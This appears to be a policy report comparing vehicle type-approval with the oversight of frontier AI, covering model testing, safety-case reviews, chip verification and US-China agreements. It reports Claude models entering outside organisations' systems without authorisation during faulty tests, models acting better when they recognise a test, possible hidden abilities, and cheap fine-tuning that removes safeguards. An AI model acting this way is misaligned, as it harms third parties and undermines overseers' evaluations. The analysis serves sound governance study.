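| Check on vehicles | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the manufacturer | outside review of a developer's risk report | reviewers depend on the access the developer gives them |
| Test of the type | tests of a model before release | results change with prompts, tools and further training |
| Conformity of production | comparison of the model on sale with the tested one | outsiders rarely have a copy of the original |
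| Reports from the road | incident reports and searches of usage records | most records are private, and no common rate exists |
| Recall | update or shutdown of a hosted model | nobody can recall downloaded copies |

A government can test a released AI model roughly as the West Virginia engineers tested the Jetta. American officials have tested Chinese open-weight models without asking the developers' permission, and a Chinese institute could question an American model through an account in a third country. Neither can test a model that the developer keeps to itself. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) reported on one such model, which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the strongest of its models that people outside the company were using at the time.

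Unlike an unreleased car in a locked workshop, which endangers few people, an unreleased AI model can already write its developer's code and, if something goes wrong, reach other people's computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a faulty set-up had put them online. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

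Released models are hard to check too, because a small change can undo the safety training that a tester approved. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by *fine-tuning* it, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. They needed ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing. Tools also matter, because a model that might only describe how to break into a network can attempt it when given a command line.

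Researchers have developed something like a conformity check for AI models. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) compared the answers of 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models with those of the original weights, and found that eleven gave measurably different answers. This comparison was possible because anyone can download the original weights. To check a closed model, a foreign regulator would first need the developer to provide a copy, or at least a trustworthy set of reference answers.

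### Crashes per mile, and incidents per what?

Regulators can compare two fleets of cars by their crashes per mile, because everyone can agree on what a mile is. They can also work out how much evidence they need. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

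The four Anthropic incidents show how difficult it would be to calculate a similar rate for AI. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That search had missed some records, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident in August while collecting material for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Four incidents in 481 million records is a rate of about one in 120 million.

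The same events produce rates that differ by a factor of more than 2,000 depending on which records are counted, because most of the 481 million records came from situations in which the model had little or no opportunity to do harm. Regulators would have to define what counts as an opportunity before they could compare developers. They would also need access to the records, which only Anthropic could search, whereas Austin's school district had its own cameras.

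AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better then than in real use. The effect is similar to that of Volkswagen's software, although nobody has to program it deliberately. In a March review, METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, warned that this could weaken the results of Anthropic's tests. The EU dealt with the diesel problem by measuring cars' emissions on real roads. The equivalent for AI is to examine what models do in ordinary use, but developers hold most of that evidence.

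### Does the safety case carry over?

Developers have begun to write arguments that resemble a vehicle safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including unreleased ones. In the section on *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight claims. For example, it argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from testers, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had escaped notice.

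The main purpose of a safety case is to let outsiders examine its argument in detail. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

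METR's reason for agreeing will not last. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls this kind of reason an *inability* argument, meaning that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The paper distinguishes it from arguments that safeguards would stop the system or that its behaviour is trustworthy. A taxi company could soundly argue that its cars were safe because they never exceeded walking pace, but it would need a new argument as soon as it wanted to drive faster. AI developers are in a similar position because they make their systems more capable every few months.

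METR had relied partly on the same reasoning a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The margin has since narrowed in at least one area, the risk that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own development. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

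The form of the safety case carries over to frontier AI, but the evidence for AI safety cases is still weak. Reviewers often have to judge whether the developer would have noticed a problem if one existed.

They also need access. The October review used only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it removed nothing. That month the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and it had no veto over the risk analysis they published, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic kept the right to black out confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect secrets that could help other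 developers move faster.

Those redactions are meant to exclude readers such as a reviewer from a rival state. China could read METR's conclusions, but it would have to trust an American organisation's account of the evidence behind them. It might still be useful for each country to appoint its own reviewers and publish their verdicts, much as foreign authorities rely on a German type approval. But type approval is tolerable to those authorities because they can buy a car and test it themselves, which China cannot do with Anthropic's unreleased model.

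Type approval also suits a product with a clear launch date, but an AI developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. In its June progress report, METR (2026) considered periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than an assessment of each model at public release. METR had tried this approach in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). California's SB 53 also focuses on the company and, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), makes public bodies responsible for verifying developers' claims.

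### What one rival could verify about another

Rivals that cannot inspect each other's AI models could check the computers that train and run them. Training a frontier model requires many specialised chips, which are harder to hide than software. An agreement might require each side to declare its large data centres, account for its chips, admit inspectors or submit models to shared tests.

| Method | What it could establish | State in 2026 | Main cost |
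|---|---|---|---|
| Declared computing sites | where the largest clusters are | outsiders can already identify many from satellite images and permits | gives a rival a list of valuable targets |
| Chip accounting | whether chips are where their owner says | location checks exist, but past sales leave large gaps | requires supply records and trust in the chip's own security |
| Inspection | number of chips, later perhaps their use | counting could start at once; monitoring of use is immature | exposes hardware and security arrangements |
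| Shared tests | what a particular model can do | practical for released models | exposes test methods and abilities of military value |

Larger training sites are easier to spot. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, about 3,300 chips would complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in 90 days. They would draw roughly 5 megawatts with cooling, and from above the site would look like many ordinary data centres. A run fifty times larger would need over 160,000 chips and more than 200 megawatts, which would require its own substation and large banks of cooling equipment. The research group Epoch AI has tracked such sites since 2025 with satellite images and building permits, so declarations about the largest ones would be fairly easy to check.

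A country that wanted to hide a large training run could divide it among many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that advances in distributed training will let many data centres act almost as one, which makes covert sites hard to detect. It considers tracking chips more promising than searching for buildings, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

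Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. An inspector who checks the serial numbers of 300 chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The check takes little work and reveals nothing about the models, but it would not find chips that the country never declared. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. An agreement would therefore have to start from a stock of chips that neither government can count exactly. National totals also leave out computing power rented abroad. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that new American restrictions are aimed at Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres.

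Timing a chip's replies can help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 400 kilometres away. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind. China is unlikely to welcome it from an American company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any. The American and Chinese governments would probably have to design and examine such a system together before either relied on it.

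Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also borrows a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare nuclear plants with their declared plans. In a data centre, the same check could reveal a hidden room of undeclared chips. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, ranging from security features inside the chips to protection for whistleblowers. If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the six would expose it. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but a government that controls the site, the staff and the police could defeat several at once. Many of the devices also have not been built or have not been tested against a determined opponent.

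Some proposals go much further than counting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, calls for continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips. If inspectors could not establish that a cluster was complying, its owner would have to switch it off. The commentary compares this with American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless a federal inspector is present. The comparison fairly answers the objection that private companies would never tolerate permanent inspectors, although slaughterhouse inspectors work for the company's own government rather than a foreign rival.

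Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to inspecting AI laboratories. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear safeguards, while one frontier data centre costs billions. Governments would worry more about what inspectors learn. They would also have to define compliance, because even a perfect record of computing would show only how much training took place, not whether the resulting model is safe.

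*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust as long as each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. But if a missed violation could give the violator a decisive military lead, even an 88% chance of detection may leave a government unwilling to hold back.

### Which safety research rivals could share

Better verification methods would help, but developing them with a rival is risky. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine four risks across four areas of research. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

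| Risk | Verification methods | Protocols | Shared infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | low for most methods | low | possible, but the added effect may be small | mostly indirect |
| Greater gain for the rival | avoidable if both sides already know the facts | minimal | possible, though partners might notice | high for ways to draw out a model's best performance |
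| Exposure of secrets | a concern for hardware and site visits | avoidable | depends on what the partners share | high for cyberattack tests, low for bias |
| Sabotage or misuse | hidden backdoors | no direct route, but states may steer standards | misuse of computing, backdoors | low for shared datasets, higher for joint tests |
| **Overall** | **less challenging** | **less challenging** | **more challenging** | **more challenging** |

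The verdict on verification is favourable because a method can confirm a claim without discovering anything new. A method that proves how much computing went into a training run, for example, need not reveal how to train a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of fixed resolution. A partner might still build a secret flaw into the verification tools so that it can fake compliance later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

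Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for protecting model weights from theft. They mostly record what the participants already know, so they reveal little. The vehicle rules have the same advantage. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments can use the drafting of protocols to promote their own industries, and the vehicle rules share this weakness.

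Shared infrastructure ranges from harmless test software to a jointly run computing cluster. Bucknall and colleagues worry more about the cluster, because a partner could use it to develop dangerous systems. The risk in sharing evaluations often comes from the techniques, which can also improve a model's performance. Telling a language model to "think step by step", for example, once improved its results on many tasks. A precise test for a dangerous ability can also serve as a target for someone trying to build it. The researchers recommend that rivals start with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model had already seen the test questions in training, rather than avoid either area.

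The ranking covers only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits for others to assess, so it cannot settle where governments should begin. A shared definition of an incident is safe to negotiate but would not reveal an incident that a developer concealed. A joint test of a dangerous ability might be more useful despite the greater exposure. The ranking's assessment of verification also applies to research on verification methods, but admitting a rival's inspectors to a working data centre would be a much bigger step.

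In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. They did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because the US government doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each side brought its own instruments to the other's test site and measured one explosion there. The experiment helped them agree on inspection rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

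Chinese and Western researchers have begun the preliminary work for AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad commitments into specific claims that each can check, using methods based on oversight, proof or infrastructure. It finds that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, with officials and companies involved. In a modest trial, engineers from both countries could use a small cluster of older chips in a third country to test whether one team can detect a training run that the other tries to hide.

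## What rivals have agreed on AI and the proposals modelled on product rules

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed in writing to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. For anything beyond that, outsiders have to rely on one side's account of a meeting. The two governments are a long way from letting each other's engineers look for hidden training runs.

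### Two written promises

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), one of which concerns AI. The two countries would hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House released a fact sheet with the same two commitments. In the fact sheet, the White House stated that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry's English text uses "AI".

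The American side had proposed the channel a few days earlier, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Neither government has published a list of the incidents that would call for a warning. By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

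A channel is also of little use if one side refuses to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought the working groups it set up were important, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw them as an effort to make the US-China relationship depend less on the two leaders personally. The vehicle talks in Geneva have that advantage, because officials below the level of ministers keep them going between votes.

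### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their officials have since described several understandings on AI, but much of the detail comes only from the American side.

| Understanding | Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | both governments, in writing | its agenda and powers |
| Channel for AI incidents | both governments, in writing | which incidents count, and who answers |
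| Exchange on testing models before release | Bessent, as an expectation | whether it took place |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | what "minimum" means |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, on television | whether it covers every decision or only major operations |

None of these binds either country. The exchange on testing would have been the most similar to the vehicle engineers' work. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for evaluating advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the Chinese account of the meeting nor press reports of Bessent's remarks afterwards mention such an exchange, although officials may have held one without announcing it.

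Trump told NBC that the leaders thought it was good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump's remarks in that account cover Taiwan and the general relationship but do not mention AI.

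Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The difference matters for weapons such as the guns on some warships, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. Using them this way would break the first version of the rule but not the second. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

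Presidents Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower question in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. That commitment had no means of verification either, but each government could cite the other's published account.

### Trump's speech and the June vote

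On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). In September he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Yet in June an American delegate had voted in a UN forum for common rules on software that drives cars.

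The vote conflicts with the speeches less than it seems to, because a yes vote committed the United States to consider the GTR and explain its decision, but did not regulate any American company. A company that wants to sell cars without steering wheels also has a reason to want federal officials working on the subject, because it needs them to change old safety standards. No comparable federal standard keeps an AI developer from releasing a model, so for the developer a new rule is more likely to add a delay than remove one.

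The setting was also different. Few voters have heard of WP.29, and its delegates discuss individual paragraphs of the rules. A president addressing other heads of government states a general position to a large audience, and Trump's is that the United States must stay ahead.

Different officials also handle the two subjects. NHTSA represents the United States on vehicles, while the Treasury has led the recent AI talks with China alongside negotiations on tariffs, farm purchases and investment. That gives the AI talks a powerful sponsor but exposes them to disputes over other issues. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen, a consultant who attended the business meetings in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

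Cooperation can evidently continue while the president criticizes regulation. On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", days after his Treasury secretary had proposed the incident channel. But a rule on frontier AI is very unlikely to escape notice as the vehicle rule did, because the White House follows AI closely. American technical staff would therefore need political approval much earlier.

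### Britain, the UN and China

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

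The G20 is a sensible choice in one respect, since the United States, China, Russia and the EU all belong to it. In Osaka in 2019, its members endorsed AI principles based on those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. But those principles were so general that national policies could stay largely unchanged, and the same could easily be true of the compact. "Independent checks" could mean an official with access to an unreleased model or an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays.

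Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain did the reverse with driverless cars, passing the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, two years before the vote in Geneva. A government that has written a rule knows which provisions it can enforce, and can show other governments a text that works.

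The UN's efforts have produced more discussion than rules. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored, and then a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither resolution created duties for developers. In August 2025 the assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The United States still voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, which passed by 117 votes to 2.

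The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, and company leaders asked it for more than governments were offering. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with agreements that any country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

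China presents itself as the more willing partner. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an action plan in 2025, and in July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes its appeal to developing countries as a promise to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". China also wants the United States to relax its chip controls, so Beijing closely links a safety agreement to access to technology. Washington considers restricting that access part of its own security. The drafters of the vehicle GTR did not have to settle such a dispute, because the regulation was not expected to cover who could buy the parts.

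### Certifying countries

The bodies above cannot keep an unsafe product out of a market, so some researchers have looked to systems in which governments can.

Robert Trager and colleagues developed one such proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Members of a new International AI Organisation would agree on minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI. The organisation would then examine each jurisdiction's laws and regulators and certify the jurisdiction, rather than individual companies or models, if it met the standards. Members would pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

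The proposal combines the market pressure behind Regulation 155 with the 1958 Agreement's reliance on foreign authorities. It adds an examination of the authorities themselves, which WP.29 does not carry out. Trager and colleagues took that idea partly from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that audits how governments supervise their airlines.

Thailand's experience shows how much such an audit can achieve. In 2015 ICAO auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and American regulators lowered the country's safety rating, which prevented new Thai services to the United States. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew its public warning in October 2017, but the Americans did not restore the rating until April 2025.

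For AI, the method requires customs officers or regulators to find out which models were used to make a product. They can see an airline's name on an aircraft, but they may not know that a company in a certified country used a renamed open-weight model to design a machine or write its software. The congressional inquiry into Chinese models found such hidden use inside the United States. Governments could require importers to record the models they use, but importers may not know which models their suppliers used.

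Even with good records, it would be hard to penalise the countries that matter most. Japan could restrict Thai airlines without much harm to itself. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, Japan would have to turn away a huge range of goods and services from its main military ally. The same penalty against China would disrupt supply chains almost everywhere, and both governments would know when they were audited that they were hard to penalise.

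Supporters could reply that the system does not have to start with its hardest case. The 1958 Agreement took effect between France and Sweden alone, and a group of medium-sized countries could build a market that American and Chinese developers wanted to enter. That might influence how developers treat customers there, but it would do less about a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. The proposal also leaves out military AI.

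Chip exports would give the organisation more leverage, but only if the United States changed the purpose of its controls. Trager and colleagues' plan would exempt countries that regulate AI properly, whereas China cannot escape the present controls by doing so. A certificate would appeal to China much less if it didn't bring access to chips, and Washington would be reluctant to let an international body decide when China had earned that access.

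### Four possible institutions

Lewis Ho and colleagues considered a wider range of tasks in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). They proposed four models and drew on existing organisations for each.

| Proposed institution | Main task | Existing model | Nearest thing in the vehicle system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | establish what experts agree on about risks and opportunities | the UN's climate science panel | technical work before a rule |
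| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO | WP.29, but with monitoring |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | none |
| AI Safety Project | bring leading researchers together with large computing resources | CERN, the European physics laboratory | none |

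The UN's scientific panel already does part of the commission's job. It can help delegates start from the same facts, as vehicle engineers could largely assume they did. But experts still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and a government that dislikes the panel's findings can blame them on who its members are.

Of these proposals, the governance organisation is the most similar to WP.29. It depends on governments agreeing on standards before the technology makes them obsolete. The driverless rules took about ten years, while leading AI developers replace their best models within months. A standard that set pass marks for one generation of models might be useless by the time delegates voted on it. Rules about management systems and safety cases would go out of date more slowly but leave more to the judgment of national regulators.

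Getting states to join is a further difficulty for the organisation, and Ho and colleagues discuss incentives such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out. WP.29 never needed threats, because a state could join the 1998 Agreement without giving up much. An AI organisation with real monitoring would demand more of its members, so it would need to offer or threaten more to get them to join.

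The collaborative and the safety project have no precedent in vehicle regulation because WP.29 neither distributes nor designs cars. Sharing advanced AI through the collaborative would help countries that fear exclusion, but it could also spread dangerous abilities. The safety project's joint laboratory would need access to leading models that companies and governments want to protect, and it might draw scarce researchers away from the companies where they can influence a model before release.

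### A framework centred on the UN

Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious plan in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. They wrote it for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, with contributors from Chinese technology companies and from universities in several countries, including Russia, Germany and Britain. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge also worked on Trager's certification proposal.

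Zeng and colleagues draw lessons from nuclear safety's combination of inspections and technical help, climate policy's repeated scientific assessments, the World Trade Organization's binding dispute settlement, and the World Health Organization's legal requirement that countries report outbreaks. They want a system centred on the UN with enough authority to work over the long term.

The framework resembles the vehicle system mainly in its forum, a UN process that any state can enter. WP.29 makes little use of the central authority that Zeng and colleagues admire elsewhere. Its parties let a committee write the text because they kept the power to refuse it. The framework assumes that powerful states would accept more central authority over AI, a technology they value more and understand less than vehicles.

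Recent events at the WTO and the WHO, which the proposals cite as examples, give reason for doubt. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses a case can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to a body that does not function. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. Both organisations still do useful work, but neither can compel a great power to cooperate.

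Zeng and colleagues also describe export controls on chips as part of a zero-sum approach that reduces the room for cooperation. They may well be right, but an American administration that has just tightened its controls is unlikely to accept that view as the starting point for a treaty. The framework's more limited parts, such as shared scientific assessments and incident reporting, do not depend on settling this dispute.

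### Products with AI inside

Another UNECE group of experts, which works on product regulation and trade, set out a plan in the United Nations' *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024). The plan is a *common regulatory arrangement*, a voluntary set of principles that national agencies can adopt to bring their product rules closer together. It excludes driverless cars and autonomous weapons because other arrangements cover them.

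An agency begins by sorting products by risk. It may require no assessment for low-risk products, and it can let suppliers of limited-risk products declare that their products comply. High-risk products, such as some hospital equipment, would normally go to an independent assessor. As in the testing of a driverless car, the assessor lists the hazards, works out the situations in which they could arise, and tests the most likely and most dangerous situations. Human decision-making should remain part of high-risk uses wherever possible.

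An agency that adopts the arrangement also signals that it will accept independent AI assessments that follow the same principles, a light version of mutual recognition. After sale, independent auditors regularly check products that updates may have changed. Products that no longer comply should come off the market, and a critical failure should lead to an international alert.

The arrangement's procedure depends on a product having a reasonably clear use, as a factory robot does. A general-purpose model has no single risk category, so the procedure suits a machine better than a chatbot, even though the arrangement's definition of AI includes generative services that run over the internet.

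The drafters concede that meeting a standard cannot show that an AI system is safe, that assessors cannot look inside it, and that it may behave differently in similar conditions. Yet they want later audits to use criteria with a simple result, compliant or non-compliant. Auditors can use such criteria to check whether a company kept its records or fixed a known fault, but the criteria are much less suitable for deciding whether a model might help someone attack a hospital.

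Recognising each other's assessments would also not reduce rivals' fear of deliberate sabotage. The arrangement could therefore be useful for many ordinary products, such as medical scanners, without ending the security bans.

### A common incident report, step by step

A standard form for reporting serious AI incidents would be much easier to agree on than any of these institutions. The channel between Washington and Beijing also lacks a description of what the two governments should warn each other about, and the form would provide one.

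Suppose Japan proposes a common form for reporting AI incidents in 2027, and the participating governments follow rules like those of the 1998 Agreement, adopting the form by consensus with no duty to enact it. Japan could start from the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), which has 29 items, seven of them compulsory, and draws partly on the OECD's experience with product recalls. China and Russia are not OECD members, so they would want to rework the text in a forum where they had a vote.

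The drafters would next compare national rules. California's SB 53 generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice sets a two-day limit for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and longer limits for other harm. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report significant incidents within an hour. Reconciling these deadlines could take years, so delegates following the vehicle method would leave deadlines, penalties and decisions about publication to each government and agree only on what a report contains.

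They would still need to define an incident. A workable first definition might cover deaths, serious disruption of essential services, theft of a frontier model's weights, and cases where a model enters outside computers without permission. It would leave out political speech and military systems. Each report would give the date, the model and version, the tools the model could use, the harm, whether the danger was continuing, and what the developer had done about it.

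Before voting, every delegation could fill in the reporting form for the same past cases. In one case, Anthropic's models entered outside systems during faulty security tests. A German official might count this as four incidents, and a Chinese official as one faulty set-up. In another, attackers used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks. DeepSeek may not have known about the attack, so the drafters would have to let the victim's government file a report as well.

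The trial should also show which details are too sensitive to share. If the form required a working description of an attack, both sides would have the same fear that American officials already have about China's early reporting of security flaws. The form could instead record the type of weakness and whether a fix exists, while the company keeps the technical details until it has fixed the problem.

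If the governments adopted the form by consensus in June 2029, with a few abstentions, no developer would have to use it yet. Each government that voted yes would still have to put it through its domestic process, and the results would probably differ.

- The European Commission could adopt it fairly quickly as a template for the incident reports that the AI Act already requires.
- China could turn it into a mandatory national standard and add items of its own, as it did with vehicle cybersecurity.
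- The United States might have no federal law under which to require it. An agency could recommend the form to companies, and California could accept it for reports under SB 53. If Washington decided against adoption, it would owe the other parties a written explanation within 60 days.

By June 2030, any government that had not decided would have to report on its progress. By then, developers that work in several countries would have their own reason to support the form, since they could send the same description of an incident to several regulators. Researchers could also compare figures more reliably. Zeng and colleagues cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but the OECD monitor that produced these figures collects incidents from news reports, so some of the increase must reflect greater press interest.

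A common form would not oblige a government to tell its rival anything. Each side will share information only if it expects to gain from the exchange. Suppose each country has one serious incident a year that could also endanger the other. Sending a warning does the sender 1 unit of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrecy, and spares the receiver 4, so if both sides send warnings, each gains 3 a year. A government that conceals an incident avoids 1 unit of harm. If the other side finds out, it stops sending warnings, and both lose the yearly gain of 3.

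With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss from concealment is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for every future year the channel would have lasted. The government then does better by being honest only if it expects the channel to last at least four more years. With a 50% chance, one more year is enough. A channel that depends on two leaders and a short trade truce may not last long, so honesty is the better choice only if concealment has a good chance of being discovered. Reports from third countries such as South Korea would raise that chance without requiring Washington or Beijing to admit inspectors.
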